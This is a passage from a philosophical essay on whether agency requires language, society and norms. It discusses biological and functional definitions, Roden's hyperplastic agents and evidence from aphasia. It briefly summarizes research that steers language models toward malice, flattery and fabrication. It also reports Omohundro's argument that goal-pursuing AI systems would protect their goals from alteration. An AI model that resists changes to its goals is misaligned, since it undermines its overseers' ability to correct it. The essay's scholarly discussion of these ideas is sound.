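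This partly explains how there could be standards before anyone had thoughts, which Brandom could not explain. The ticket-taker's past behavior fitted many rules, and so does a bacterium's. But the bacterium's standard comes from its needs rather than its past behavior, so a bacterium could break the standard every time.

However, this standard is coarse. Davidson could accept that his earthworm fails by this standard when it eats poison, and still deny that the worm mistook the poison for food. Self-maintenance directly explains only how the poison harms the worm, and the worm can be harmed without being wrong about anything.

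Much of what capable agents do also has little to do with survival. Barandiaran and colleagues reply that habits and patterns of brain activity can sustain themselves too, and so can have norms of their own. That might cover collecting gravel. But smoking is a self-sustaining habit, and by the habit's own standard a smoker who quits has failed. They might answer that the standard is the coherence of her behaviour as a whole, so quitting could count as a success if smoking conflicts with the rest of what she does.

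Barandiaran and colleagues' account of agency requires neither language nor society. They allow that an agent may depend heavily on a community while it develops, but once it is an agent, its agency does not depend on other agents. They hold that being alive and having to regulate one's interactions is enough for agency, but they do not require life and leave room for agents that have no metabolism.

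### Defining agency by how a system works

In 2004, Luciano Floridi and Jeff Sanders proposed a definition of agency that has three criteria and doesn't mention self-maintenance, as Fourie (2026) reports in *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems*. A system is interactive if it and its environment act on each other, autonomous if it can change its state without responding directly to something outside it, and adaptable if it can change the rules by which its state changes.

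Christian List's account of agency requires something closer to a mind. An agent must have states that represent how things are and others that represent how it would like them to be, and it must be able to act on both. These states can exist in biological, social or electronic "hardware", where social hardware means organisations such as firms, courts and governments. List thinks these organisations really are agents, because nobody could make sense of what they do without treating them as having goals. Manuel Velasquez objected to an earlier theory of this kind, arguing that only the members of a corporation literally have intentions. Either way, firms are poor examples of agents without language, because their members use language to run them. List's claim about electronic hardware is more relevant here, because it allows for an agent that isn't made up of speakers.

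The ability to consider several possible actions may matter more to agency than having any particular kind of state. Davoody Beni (2026) argues in *Agency as a functional kind* that the essential property of agents is that they can make counterfactual models, which represent what would happen if they did one thing or another. The definition is meant to cover both natural and artificial agents. The seabed machine would meet it if its control process compared the predicted outcomes of the crawlers staying on the slope and leaving it, but not if cracks in the rock simply triggered a retreat.

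In *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, Patrick Butlin (2022) argues that machines trained by reinforcement learning are agents, while those trained by supervised learning are not. In supervised learning, engineers give a system examples with the right answers attached, such as photographs labelled "cat" or "dog". In reinforcement learning, the system tries things out and receives rewards, and it may learn to give up a small reward now for a larger one later. Both kinds of system learn to produce different outputs for different inputs, so Fred Dretske's criteria for agency do not distinguish between them. Butlin distinguishes them because only reinforcement learning is sensitive to whether an output is useful for getting something else. A year later, in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, he added that some reinforcement learners use a model of their environment to search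 ahead through possible actions, which he thinks may reasonably be called acting for reasons.

Dung, in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, thinks this is too quick. A system that calculates which action will turn out best is pursuing goals in a sophisticated way, but the facts it uses may not be reasons *for it*. Dung suggests that they would be if the system had beliefs and could think about its reasons as reasons, and endorse or revise them. This is similar to answerability, except that it doesn't require anyone else to answer to. Dung presents this capacity as one way for a system to have reasons of its own and leaves open whether there are others.

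Dung treats acting for reasons as only one of five dimensions of agency. The others are pursuing goals, acting without being prompted, affecting the world without help, and planning. A system can score high on some and low on others, so asking which of two systems is more of an agent may not make sense. Bacteria and chess programs both pursue goals in a minimal sense, because ascribing goals to them helps predict what they do. A pocket calculator does not, since it doesn't seek out or maintain anything.

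### From the thermostat to the mine

A thermostat, a bacterium and the seabed machine can serve as test cases for the definitions by Barandiaran and colleagues and by Floridi and Sanders. A chess program that learns by playing is a useful fourth case because it learns but does nothing to maintain itself.

| | Barandiaran and colleagues | Floridi and Sanders |
|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | No. Its owner chooses the temperature, and regulating it does not sustain the thermostat. | No. It reacts to the room but cannot change its own rules. |
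| Bacterium swimming towards food | Yes. | Yes, if adjusting its sensitivity to chemicals counts as changing its rules. |
| Chess program that learns | No. Its programmers chose the goal, and winning does not sustain the program. | Yes. |
| Seabed machine | Probably. | Yes. |

The thermostat fails both tests, but one with a clock that learned when the household got up would pass Floridi and Sanders's, because it would be autonomous and adaptable by their criteria. *Agency from a causal perspective* treats the freedom to do different things as a matter of degree, and a thermostat has very little of it because it can vary only the output of a heater.

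The seabed mine is harder to judge by the biological definition. Its processes sustain one another, since digging supplies metal, the metal becomes cutters, and the cutters dig. It doesn't matter that a company built it. Its single control process is more of a problem, because Barandiaran and colleagues say that a central controller with a fixed standard of its own would act on the rest of a system like an outside force, so the system as a whole would not be regulating itself. But the mine has rebuilt parts of its control process, which would presumably fail eventually if the crawlers stopped bringing metal for repairs. The mine is therefore probably an agent, though perhaps not in everything it does. If it also stacked ingots on a platform every month for company ships that no longer come, the stacking would meet only the company's standard, so by this definition the mine would not be acting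 as an agent when it stacked them.

The two definitions classify the chess program differently because only one requires a system's goals to be its own. Barandiaran and colleagues say that a system that merely optimises a goal its designers fixed is not a model of agency, and Barandiaran and a co-author have since concluded that current language models are not agents. Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, start from Floridi and Sanders's criteria but reach a similar conclusion about today's AI, largely because its designers specify its objectives in advance.

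That can't be the whole reason, because no bacterium chose to want sugar. Natural selection gave it that goal, just as programmers gave the chess program the goal of winning. Barandiaran and colleagues offer a better reason, that the bacterium exists only because it keeps pursuing its goal. If the programmers deleted the chess program whenever it lost, its existence would also depend on winning, but only because they had decided to delete it. Winning would not produce anything the program runs on, the way digging produces the mine's cutters.

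A definition of agency based on how a system works can still be hard to meet. *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models* (van Lier and Muñoz-Gil, 2024) requires that what an agent does depend partly on what it has learned and achieved as an individual. This definition doesn't require life or consciousness, but it excludes single-celled organisms, which seem to react like others of their kind regardless of what has happened to them. The mine would do well by this standard, since its maps, cutters and methods all come from its own past. The definitions therefore conflict over bacteria as well as chess programs, but none of them requires an agent to have language or company.

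### Is this a dispute about a word?

When definitions differ this much, people may be using one word for several things. In *Comparative Perspectives on Agency*, a report on a symposium in Canada, Facal (2026) notes that AI researchers often call systems agents without implying that they have a point of view or are responsible for anything, whereas philosophers usually mean more. *Agency in Humans and AI* (2026) recommends giving up the search for a single definition and describing agents along several dimensions, much as Dung does.

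Butterfill (2001), in *Two Kinds of Purposive Action*, distinguishes actions that have a purpose although the agent is not aware of any reason for them from actions that happen *because* the agent is aware of a reason. This distinction may account for some of the disagreement. The spider is an agent if "agency" covers both kinds of action, but probably isn't if it covers only the second, and no further research on spiders is needed to conclude this.

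Fourie also distinguishes between kinds of agent that the single word "agent" covers. He classifies agents as moral or legal, individual or collective, and human or non-human, which gives eight combinations. He considers three conventional: the human adult as a moral agent, the human adult as a legal agent, and the corporation as a legal agent. He considers three more contested, such as a nation that bears moral responsibility for a war. The two he considers controversial are the non-human individual as a moral agent and as a legal agent.

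The seabed machine would be a non-human individual. Fourie argues that we can ask whether it is a legal agent without first deciding whether it is a moral one. A legislature could make the machine a legal person, able to own the ore it mines and liable for damages if it cut a telephone cable, without settling whether the machine believed the cable was there.

To find out whether a dispute is verbal, we can stop using the disputed word and see what people still disagree about. For the bacterium, very little disagreement remains, since everyone agrees about what it can and can't do. Some biologists would drop the word "agent" anyway, because they think natural selection explains why bacteria behave as they do.

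Even if everyone agreed on whether to call the seabed machine an agent, much of the disagreement would remain. Davidson's language requirement is more than a definition of "agent". Whatever we called the machine, he would deny that it believes there is ore to the east. List would say that it does believe this if it has a state that represents ore there and guides its digging in the right way. Wolfendale's claim that only speakers can go beyond the problems they were made for is even less a matter of definition, because a machine that did so without language would prove it wrong.

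### The shmagent

The ambiguity of "agent" is more serious when it affects an argument. Philosophers known as constitutivists try to derive norms from the nature of agency. *Nature, agency, and the nature of agency* (Walden 2018) gives several examples. Christine Korsgaard derives the requirement to take the means to one's ends and Kant's requirement to act only on principles that could be laws for everyone. David Velleman derives the aim of understanding oneself. Paul Katsafanas thinks agents must keep seeking challenges to overcome.

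Critics accuse such arguments of equivocating on "agent". The constitutivist uses the word broadly, to cover anyone who does anything, when arguing that nobody can escape the norms of agency. But the argument that agency has interesting norms relies on a narrower sense, which covers only agents who reflect on themselves or seek out challenges, and people can avoid being agents in that sense.

The bounded view is open to the same charge. The argument that Roden reconstructs works only if "agent" means the same thing in the premise about all agents and the premise about posthumans. If "agent" means only something that pursues goals and gets things done, it is easy to accept that posthumans would be agents, but the claim that all agents answer to shared norms needs much more support. That claim is easier to accept if "agent" means something that can justify itself, but then the premise about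 posthumans needs much more support.

David Enoch made the objection to constitutivism famous in 2006 by inventing the "shmagent", which is like an agent except that it lacks whatever aim the constitutivist considers essential to agency. If the constitutivist says that every agent must aim to understand itself, a shmagent can reply that it is happy not to be an agent.

Constitutivists answer that a shmagent who asks why it should be an agent is already exercising agency, because questions about how to live arise only for agents. Walden finds versions of this reply in Ferrero, Velleman and Matthew Silverstein. Enoch responded in 2011 that being unable to avoid an activity does not give anyone a reason to meet its standards. A prisoner whose guards make him play chess can't avoid playing, but he may have no reason to try to win.

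Constitutivists and Enoch disagree about whether norms have authority over a shmagent, not about whether a capable shmagent could exist. The constitutivist reply is of little use in deciding whether one could exist, because it works only against shmagents that ask questions, and the seabed machine has never asked any. A constitutivist could say that the norms apply only to beings that can ask, but then the norms don't hold for every capable being that pursues goals, and the seabed machine may be one of the exceptions.

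Walden points out that showing that one argument equivocates does not show that the next one will. Elijah Millgram has tried to rule out all such arguments at once by comparing agency to computer programming. It would be silly to ask which style of programming is metaphysically necessary, since programmers invented the styles to solve problems and may invent more. Millgram thinks ways of organising action are also inventions. If so, nobody could list them all beforehand, as Roden says of agents.

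Walden doubts that agency can so easily be freed from having a nature. Sartre's view that facts about a person never settle what she is already makes a substantial claim about what every agent must be like. Walden suggests that agency is an "essentially contested" kind, as art is. Artists keep making things that force critics to reconsider what art is, and new agents might likewise force us to reconsider what agency is. This would support the unbounded view, but it would also mean that the minimal definitions of agency are no more final than the demanding ones.

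### How far can minimal agency go?

Defenders of the unbounded view can equivocate too. A bacterium is an agent in the minimal sense and has no language, so minimal agency does not require language. But this does not show that an agent as capable as a human being could do without it. Defenders of two tiers of agency deny only that anything could become a far more capable agent than a spider or a dog without learning to give reasons.

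Dung's dimensions seem to offer a way round this, but only if an agent can score high on four of them and zero for acting for reasons. The seabed machine could be described that way, since it pursues goals, needs no prompting, changes the world around it and plans years ahead. But describing such an agent doesn't show that one is possible. Dung says that the dimensions are partly related and expects long-term planning to go with general intelligence. If general intelligence in turn required reflecting on one's reasons, nothing could have the machine's scores.

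In *Emergence and Autonomous Agency*, Barandiaran (2025) traces agency from self-sustaining protocells to human autonomy. This may show that agency existed long before speech, but the lineage he traces ends in a species that speaks, so it can't show that there is another route to the abilities humans have.

Butlin's work is more promising because it identifies a way of planning without conversation. A system with a good enough model of the seabed could search ahead for the best route to the ore. How far such planning can go depends partly on whether the system can keep its plans from conflicting. People do this partly by giving reasons, as when Ana withdrew her claim about Spiderman. If the mine had no substitute for giving reasons, one crew of crawlers might tunnel east using this year's map while another filled in the same tunnel using last year's.

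Shea (2026), in *Representation and Agency*, argues that systems become more fully agents as they get better at keeping their representations consistent and directing their behaviour to a single purpose. He thinks most accounts of AI agency have overlooked this, but he expects engineers to build systems with these abilities through design or training. Neither method requires the finished system to answer to anyone. If engineers can do this for a system as capable as a person, then holding one another to account is only the way humans stay consistent, and an artificial agent could do so differently.

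## Whether an agent could defeat all human interpretation

The seabed machine cannot talk to the diver, but she can still make sense of it. She correctly predicts what it will do by assuming that it wants ore and believes the slope is unsafe. David Roden has described an agent for which this method would fail. Nobody, including the agent itself, could usefully describe it in terms of beliefs and desires. If such an agent is possible, agency does not require even belief and desire, let alone language and company.

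Roden, in *Reduction, Elimination and Radical Uninterpretability*, calls this agent hyperplastic. It can make arbitrarily fine changes to any part of its structure without losing its agency or its power to change itself. For example, a human with unpleasant memories connected with the taste of milk might need hours of therapy to get over them, but a hyperplastic agent could find the circuits that store the memories and unlink them, so that milk no longer brings them back. The agent's "brain" need not be biological. Roden took the original idea from Steve Omohundro's essay "The Basic AI Drives" (2008), which speculates about the goals of generally intelligent robots.

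One possible change would destroy the parts of the agent that make the changes, so the definition can't mean that every possible change would leave the agent intact. Roden supposes that the agent will avoid changes that would kill it or end its hyperplasticity. It therefore has to choose among changes, and his argument is about what it could know when it chooses.

### No strict laws between body and mind

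Roden takes his main premise from Davidson, who held three claims that seem to conflict: mental and physical events cause one another, a strict law covers any two events when one causes the other, and there are no strict laws for predicting or explaining mental events.

Davidson reconciled these claims by pointing out that a law applies to events only under certain descriptions. In Roden's example, Helen sees blood in the kitchen, and this causes her to believe that someone has murdered Justin. No law connects blood in kitchens with beliefs about murder. But Helen's belief is also a physical event, and a strict law may connect it with the blood under physical descriptions of both. Davidson called this view anomalous monism. It is monist because it holds that every event is physical, and anomalous because it holds that no strict law applies to events under their mental descriptions.

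Davidson argued from how people attribute beliefs that there are no such laws. Suppose a neurologist finds a pattern of activity that has always accompanied the belief that it is raining. The pattern then occurs in a man who hangs out his washing, leaves his umbrella at home and remarks on the lovely weather. We would say that he doesn't believe it is raining. A belief has to make sense alongside the other things a person believes, wants and does, and nothing in physics corresponds to this requirement. So even if the neurologist's generalisation is very good, a person's other attitudes and behaviour could always give us reason to reject it in a particular case.

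Some philosophers reply to Davidson that psychology is not special, because no science consists of exceptionless generalisations. Roden assumes for the sake of argument that Davidson is right, and adds that a similar result follows if thought depends on norms that are not just regularities in behaviour, as Brandom believes. The argument is awkward for defenders of the bounded view because the best-known of them accept some version of its premise.

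### From editing to unpredictability

If the seabed machine had complete power over its own structure, it might consider a small change to its control process. It could calculate exactly what the change would do physically, but according to Roden, it would have no way to work out whether it would still want ore afterwards or still believe that the eastern shaft is unsafe. Each of its beliefs and desires is a physical state that some edits would remove. Without laws that connect physical states with mental ones, the machine couldn't tell which edits those are.

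A hyperplastic agent also cannot rely on what happened after earlier edits. People can rely on rough generalisations about themselves, such as "I will go on believing this unless I find evidence against it", because their basic design changes little from year to year. A hyperplastic agent might have a different design tomorrow, and an edit might delete a belief that all the evidence supports.

The agent presumably edits itself according to a list of aims, which Roden calls its Agenda. If the argument so far is correct, the Agenda can't mention beliefs, desires or values, because the agent could never tell which edits would produce them. It could mention only conditions that the agent could infer from its physical make-up. Other hyperplastic agents and human beings would have the same difficulty predicting the agent. People who interpret a stranger from scratch have to assume that most of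 what the stranger believes is true and reasonable, but here they would have no use for the idea of belief. Roden concludes that hyperplastic agents would be "radically uninterpretable". He means that talking about their beliefs and desires would not help anyone understand or predict what they did, not that they would have none.

### Useful generalisations without strict laws

The absence of strict laws does not by itself prevent people from reliably inferring a mental change from a physical one. An anaesthetist knows no strict law that connects a dose of a drug with a loss of consciousness, but she still routinely puts patients to sleep and wakes them up.

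Roden's own example depends on such inferences. To get rid of the bad memory, the agent has to know which circuits store it and that unlinking them will stop milk from bringing it back. Roden might answer that he was describing the edit in human terms, and that the agent would think only about circuits. But then it is hard to see why the agent would cut that link rather than another.

His better answer is that the anaesthetist can rely on her generalisations only because all her patients have roughly the same kind of brain. How well such generalisations still hold when a system changes is partly an empirical question. Researchers can study it in artificial neural networks, because they can inspect and alter every part of them.

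In *Persona Vectors*, a study from the AI company Anthropic, Chen, Arditi, Sleight and colleagues (2025) examined three traits in two fairly small language models: malice, flattery of the user and a tendency to make things up. For each trait, they recorded the network's internal activity while it displayed the trait and while it didn't, and took the average difference. This gave them a direction in which the activity shifts when the trait is present. When they pushed the activity further in that direction, the model displayed more of the trait.

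They then trained the models further on various sets of texts, some of which displayed the traits while others only contained mistakes, such as wrong answers to mathematics problems. The more this training shifted a model's activity in the direction for a trait, the more the model displayed that trait afterwards. The correlations ranged from 0.76 to 0.97, where 1 is perfect. The researchers could also estimate from the texts, before training, how a model's character would change.

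These generalisations are reliable enough to help someone decide whether to make a change, though they are not strict laws. The researchers found the directions in the original models, and the same directions still worked after training had altered the networks. This counts against the idea that changing a system makes everything previously learned about it worthless. However, flattery is a broad trait, whereas Roden is concerned with particular attitudes, such as believing that Lima is the capital of Peru or wanting to sail round the world. The training also changed only the strengths of the connections in each network, not its overall design. Roden's agent could replace its design, and the study doesn't show whether the generalisations would still hold if it did.

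The agent could also find out what a change to itself would do without relying on old generalisations. It could copy itself, make the change in the copy and watch what the copy did for a month. It could make changes one at a time and undo any that turned out badly. A change might remove the agent's wish to undo it, which is a reason to try it on the copy first.

### Why a planner would keep itself stable

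Roden argues from what the agent *could* do to itself, but a power makes someone unpredictable only if they are likely to use it. A woman with plenty of money and no ties could move to another city any day, but her neighbours still expect to see her on Monday.

A hyperplastic agent would have good reasons to leave much of itself unchanged. Suppose the mine surveys a seam of ore that it won't need for six years. The survey will be wasted if next year's mine has no interest in ore or can't read the maps. To plan six years ahead, the mine has to keep some of its aims and methods the same for that long, or at least change them in ways it can keep track of. Omohundro's essay, which inspired the hyperplastic agent, similarly argues that systems with goals would usually try to protect those goals from alteration, because a system that stops pursuing a goal is unlikely to achieve it.

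Roden can reply that the mine would have to describe in physical terms whatever it keeps stable. But if the mine can't tell from a physical description of its future self what that self will pursue, it has no reason to survey the seam, and it is difficult to see how it could be as capable as a person. If it can tell, its physical make-up is a reliable guide to its aims, and anyone else who knew enough about that make-up could use it in the same way. What they learned might not fit the English word "want" very well, but it would tell them what the mine was going to try to bring about, which is much of what people hope to learn when they ask what somebody wants.

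An agent with a purely physical Agenda may also still have beliefs and desires. If it cuts a connection to lower a voltage, it seems to want the voltage lower and to believe that the cut will lower it. Beliefs and desires don't have to be about minds, and most aren't.

Roden presents the case as a warning rather than a proof. In 2018 he called hyperplasticity "an ideal limit" and described its purpose as "salutary not demonstrative". He meant it to show that human ideas about agency may not apply far beyond the conditions in which they developed. The warning is reasonable, because an agent wouldn't have to reach the limit to be hard to interpret. If it rebuilt itself thoroughly every hour, whatever observers learned about it would be out of date within the hour. But its knowledge of itself would go out of date just as quickly, so it would find it hard to plan even a few hours ahead.

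### Interpretation from the outside

Even if nobody could infer the agent's state of mind from its physical state, people might still be able to interpret it, because they rarely interpret anything that way. The diver takes the intentional stance towards the mine without knowing anything about its circuits. If the mine rebuilt its entire control process overnight, this would matter to her only if it changed what the mine was after or what it could find out. However it was built, the mine would still have to get its crawlers off the slope before the tremor to keep them.

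She would struggle to interpret the mine if it changed its goals as often as its circuits. It might dig ore on Monday, arrange boulders by weight on Tuesday, and do something she can't identify on Wednesday. Roden needs an agent like this, which changes what it does as well as how it is built. If the changes were frequent and deep enough, the intentional stance would stop producing predictions.

Roden would say that the mine was then an agent we couldn't interpret. Davidson, whose premise Roden uses, would say that there was no longer anything to interpret. They disagree about whether anyone can conceive of an agent that nobody could recognise as one.

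### Languages that nobody could translate

Davidson (1973), in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, considers whether some beings might think in concepts so foreign that none of their beliefs had a counterpart in ours. He assumes that a system of concepts goes with a language, or with a group of languages that people can translate into one another. A completely foreign system would then belong to a language that nobody could translate into ours, and he argues that the idea of such a language makes no sense.

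Davidson thinks that any activity we can't translate isn't speech, but that this needs an argument and can't simply be stipulated. He first considers an attempt to reach an untranslatable language by small steps. Suppose that we can translate Saturnian into English, and the Saturnians can translate Plutonian into Saturnian, but Plutonian can't be translated into English. Davidson asks how we could know that the Saturnians were translating anything. If a Saturnian seemed to tell us so, we ought to wonder whether we had understood him.

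Davidson next looks for a way to describe what a language does without appealing to translation. People often say that a language organises the world or experience. But organising a closet means arranging the things in it, such as shoes and shirts, and someone told to organise the closet itself and not its contents would be baffled. If the Plutonians' language arranges things that we can also pick out, it is a good deal like ours.

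People also say that a system of concepts fits the evidence. Davidson replies that a theory that fits all possible evidence is simply true. An alien system of concepts would then be one that was largely true but not translatable, and he thinks we don't understand what truth in a language is apart from translation. He relies on the logician Alfred Tarski's test for theories of truth. A theory of truth for German, for example, has to imply that "Schnee ist weiss" is true if and only if snow is white, and "snow is white" is a translation of the German sentence.

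Failures of translation can also be partial. A ketch sails past, and your friend says, "Look at that handsome yawl." The two kinds of boat differ in where the smaller mast stands. If your friend has good eyesight and a clear view, she probably sees the mast correctly but uses the word "yawl" a little differently from you. You can conclude this only because you assume she is right about most other things, such as that there is a boat. Philosophers call this assumption charity. Davidson says it "is not an option", meaning that interpreters must make it, because otherwise they could never get far enough to find a mistake. He concludes that no evidence could ever entitle us to say that someone else's concepts or beliefs were radically unlike ours. He also denies that this proves all speakers share a single system of concepts, because if it makes no sense to say there are many such systems, it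 makes no sense to say there is one.

Roden says that hyperplastic agents would need "an entirely different idiom" to understand themselves and one another. An example in Davidson's essay bears directly on this claim. Davidson imagines that he is Minister of Scientific Language and wants people to stop using words for thoughts, feelings and intentions, and to talk instead about the corresponding states of the body. He wonders how he could tell whether anyone had taken his advice, since the new phrases might play exactly the same role as the old ones. Similarly, if one hyperplastic agent reports that another has "a high reading in register 40", and on this basis expects it to dig towards the ore, the phrase may just be the first agent's expression for wanting ore.

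Davidson's argument is less convincing when it moves from what we could judge to what there could be. Tarski's test requires a translation into the language of whoever states the theory. A Plutonian logician could state a theory of truth for Plutonian in Plutonian, even if we couldn't state it in English. Thomas Nagel made a more general objection in *The View from Nowhere* (1986). He imagined people whose minds never develop beyond those of nine-year-olds, and who therefore can't understand much of physics. If one of them argued that nothing could be true unless they could understand it, we could see that he was wrong. We could be in a similar position ourselves.

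The argument is also about speakers. To apply it to a silent machine, Davidson needs his separate claim that nothing without a language has beliefs.

### Thinkers with another logic

Beings might also differ from us in their logic. The German logician Gottlob Frege considered this possibility in the introduction to *The Basic Laws of Arithmetic*, while attacking the view that the laws of logic describe how human minds work. On that view, the law that every object is identical with itself means only that people can't help thinking so, and beings with different minds might deny it.

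Conant (1991), in *The Search for Logically Alien Thought*, follows Frege's argument. Frege first asks whether we or the aliens would be right. His opponent can't answer, because he recognises no standard except how various creatures happen to think. If the opponent says that the aliens contradict us, he is using the ordinary idea of a contradiction, which belongs to the logic that is supposed to hold only for us. If he says that the aliens are merely different, then they don't disagree with us, any more than two cows disagree when they make different noises. The opponent would then have no grounds for saying that the aliens were reasoning at all. Frege wrote that he would regard them as showing "a hitherto unknown type of madness".

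Conant thinks it is also a mistake to conclude that beings with another logic are impossible. To judge that something is impossible, we have to understand what we are ruling out, and Frege's argument suggests that in this case we don't. Conant draws on Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Tractatus*, according to which a sentence is nonsense only because we have not given some of its words a meaning. On this view, neither "there are illogical thinkers" nor "there cannot be illogical thinkers" has a meaning yet, though somebody might still find a use for the words.

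Conant contrasts this with René Descartes's view that God could have made contradictions true. Descartes admitted that humans can't comprehend how, but he thought we could still know that God has this power, just as we can touch a mountain without being able to put our arms around it. Roden sometimes seems to want to say something similar about agents we couldn't recognise, that we can at least refer to them even though we can't understand them. Conant would ask whether there is anything there to refer to.

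Conant's reading of Frege is controversial. In *Varieties of Alien Thought*, Sullivan (2020) critically examines Conant's understanding of Frege's view of the necessity of logic. But the challenge to Roden doesn't depend on what Frege meant.

Hyperplastic agents are not illogical, since an agent that rewires itself needs to avoid believing that a wire is both connected and disconnected. The description of the agent is also intelligible as long as it is about circuits. But it is unclear what the word "agent" contributes to the phrase "an agent that nobody could recognise as an agent". In *Posthuman Life*, an agent had to have functional autonomy, but Roden later gave up that condition. If nothing replaces it, the phrase seems to describe only *something* that nobody could recognise.

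### Recognisable to whom?

Roden saw this difficulty and presented it as an argument between Scylla and Charybdis, sea monsters of Greek myth. Scylla says hyperplastics are agents although nobody could recognise them as agents, so there are agents that the criteria for agency don't cover. Charybdis finds this absurd, because a concept can't apply to things it isn't applicable to. In her view, being an agent means being recognisable as one, so hyperplastics are not agents.

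Roden thinks the interpretationist is no better off if nobody can explain what makes someone competent to recognise agents. Her view then amounts to saying that agents are whatever people with our practices call agents, which is little help in thinking about a future in which those practices, and those people, may no longer exist.

Charybdis is wrong about concepts in general. A painting can be a forgery because of how it came to exist, even if no expert could ever expose it and the forger died without telling anyone. We can say this because we know what makes a painting a forgery, apart from how people detect one. Scylla's view is coherent in the same way if there is some account of what makes a thing an agent. Barandiaran and colleagues offer one, and so does List. A version of the unbounded view that rejects every such account, as Roden's later version does, cannot be defended this way.

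How much an unrecognisable agent would show also depends on who is unable to recognise it.

Before microscopes, people couldn't see bacteria, let alone recognise them as agents. If the seabed machine took a century over every movement, a diver would mistake it for wreckage. Better instruments and longer records can correct such failures, so they don't count against the bounded view. People can also recognise something long before they understand it. Scholars had known for about half a century that the marks on Linear B clay tablets were writing when Michael Ventris deciphered the script in 1952. Similarly, a statistical test might identify something as an agent without revealing its goals.

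Other agents might be impossible for any human to interpret, however patient and well equipped. The pattern in their behaviour might involve thousands of things at once, too many for anyone to remember enough of the pattern to understand it. Nagel's example of perpetual nine-year-olds suggests that this is possible, in which case the Saturnians could understand the Plutonians although we never would. Davidson would then have to give up his claim about translation, but he could keep his claim that all thinkers talk to others, because the Plutonians do talk to others, though not to us. An agent that no human could interpret would be very strange to us, but it would still have a language, neighbours and norms, so it might satisfy all three conditions of the bounded view.

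An agent that *no* interpreter could recognise, including itself and others of its kind, is much harder to make sense of. A physicist might predict its every movement, as she can predict a falling rock's. But if no mind of any kind could find a purpose in its movements, it is hard to say what would make it more of an agent than the rock. Conant's diagnosis is most persuasive here, since the word "agent" no longer seems to mean anything when applied to it.

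Roden's hyperplastics would not defeat all interpretation. He says that if they planned their changes, they would understand themselves and one another in an idiom of their own, so they would have interpreters. People couldn't understand them, he says, "without abandoning the conceptual framework we currently use", which leaves open that people might abandon it and learn the new idiom. Children learn their first language without translating it into another, so learning a language doesn't always require translation. Whether an adult could learn the hyperplastics' idiom would depend on how complicated it was and how quickly its speakers changed.

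## Evidence from animals and from people without language

Some people have lost their language or never had one, some resourceful animals live mostly alone, and most animals give no clear sign of holding one another to norms. Unlike hyperplastic agents and the seabed machine, these cases are real. They let us consider separately how much a creature can do when it fails the linguistic, the social or the normative condition.

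### Reasoning after the loss of language

A stroke or other injury to the left side of the brain can destroy someone's ability to use language, a condition called aphasia. If people reason in the sentences of their language, someone who can no longer form or understand sentences should no longer be able to reason.

In *Evidence from formal logical reasoning* (2026), Kean, Fung and colleagues tested two men with profound aphasia, S.A. (aged 78) and G.S. (aged 50). Both had extensive damage to the brain areas that process language. They scored about as well as guessing on comprehension tests, and had great trouble working out who had splashed whom in a sentence like "The diver splashed the dolphin".

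The researchers showed the men a short list of numbers and a second list that a hidden rule had produced from it. For example, the rule might turn 5, 7 into 7, 5, 7. The men then had to write down what the rule would do to new numbers, and four correct answers in a row counted as finding the rule. S.A. found 19 of 25 rules and G.S. found 39 of 40. Neither score differed significantly from those of 40 people of similar age without brain damage. On a standard test that involves choosing the shape that completes a pattern, they scored 25 and 26 out of 30, well above average for their ages.

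Kean and colleagues also scanned the brains of 29 healthy adults. The language areas responded strongly to sentences, but no more strongly to hard logic problems than to easy ones. Searching for a number rule produced a response there less than a quarter as strong as the response to sentences.

People with aphasia have kept other abilities too. Varley, Klessinger and Romanowski (2005), in *Agrammatic but numerate*, studied three men who could still calculate despite large injuries to the left side of the brain. *Tailored automatic speech recognition in global aphasia with dysarthria*, a case report from 2026, describes a patient who has had global aphasia, which affects both speaking and understanding, since a brain haemorrhage at age 19. The patient solved 43 of 60 nonverbal puzzles. Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson (2024), in *Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought*,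 review many such cases, including people who could still plan, find their way around and work out what someone else believed. One patient who had lost most grammar did almost perfectly on tests of recognising another person's false belief.

Other patients do much worse. In *Impaired reasoning and problem-solving in individuals with language impairment due to aphasia*, Baldo, Paulraj and colleagues (2015) gave patients a card-sorting test in which they had to discover the sorting rule, which changed each time they mastered it. About 70 per cent of the patients mastered the rule at least twice out of a possible six times, but nobody with severe comprehension loss did. In *Theory of mind deficits in non-fluent primary progressive aphasia*, 14 people whose aphasia came from a progressive disease were worse than healthy people at following false beliefs in nonverbal videos, and their ability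 to produce complex sentences best predicted their scores. *Lesion-symptom mapping reveals differential relationships between language and precise versus approximate numeracy* also reports a strong relationship between language and exact number skills after brain damage.

Kean and colleagues reply that the language areas lie close to areas people use for reasoning, so a stroke often damages both. If so, patients who lose both abilities don't show that reasoning depends on language, but even one patient who loses language and can still reason shows that it doesn't. This is right, but what such a patient shows depends on which parts of language they have lost. Many of Baldo and colleagues' patients who had mainly lost grammar did well, so it may be easier to reason without grammar than without knowing what words mean. The evidence about S.A. and G.S. mostly concerns sentences, though Fedorenko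 and colleagues say that other patients had lost words as well.

A more serious limit is that both men had spoken English for more than forty years before they lost it. Davidson could say that they learned the difference between truth and error in conversation and still remember it. Watumull's *Language Is a "Quite Useless" Tool* goes further, arguing that language creates thoughts. But S.A. and G.S. still find rules they have never seen before, so if Watumull is right, language must have created a lasting ability to think, not just the particular thoughts that people put into words.

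### Growing up without a language

People who never learned a language are a better test, but there are few of them and researchers have studied them less. Deaf children whose hearing parents know no sign language may go for years with little or no language. Fedorenko and colleagues report that this lack of language harms many aspects of their thinking and delays some kinds of reasoning. Still, such people can learn mathematics, reason about how things are related and acquire a rich knowledge of the world.

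Understanding what others believe may be an exception. *Visible Social Interactions Do Not Support the Development of False Belief Understanding* (Gagne and Coppola, 2017) reports on deaf adults who had never learned a sign language and used gestures of their own, called homesign. These adults had spent their lives watching other people but did not understand false beliefs. In a typical test, a man puts his keys in a drawer and leaves, and someone else moves them to a shelf. Anyone who understands false beliefs will expect him to look in the drawer.

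This result supports Davidson's claim that creatures acquire the concept of belief through language, but it counts against his claim that nobody has beliefs without having that concept. If both claims were correct, these adults would have no beliefs, not even that it was raining. It is far more plausible that they have plenty of beliefs and an incomplete grasp of what a belief is. Davidson could answer that someone might fail the test and still have the concept. That may be true, but then the study is no evidence that the concept depends on language.

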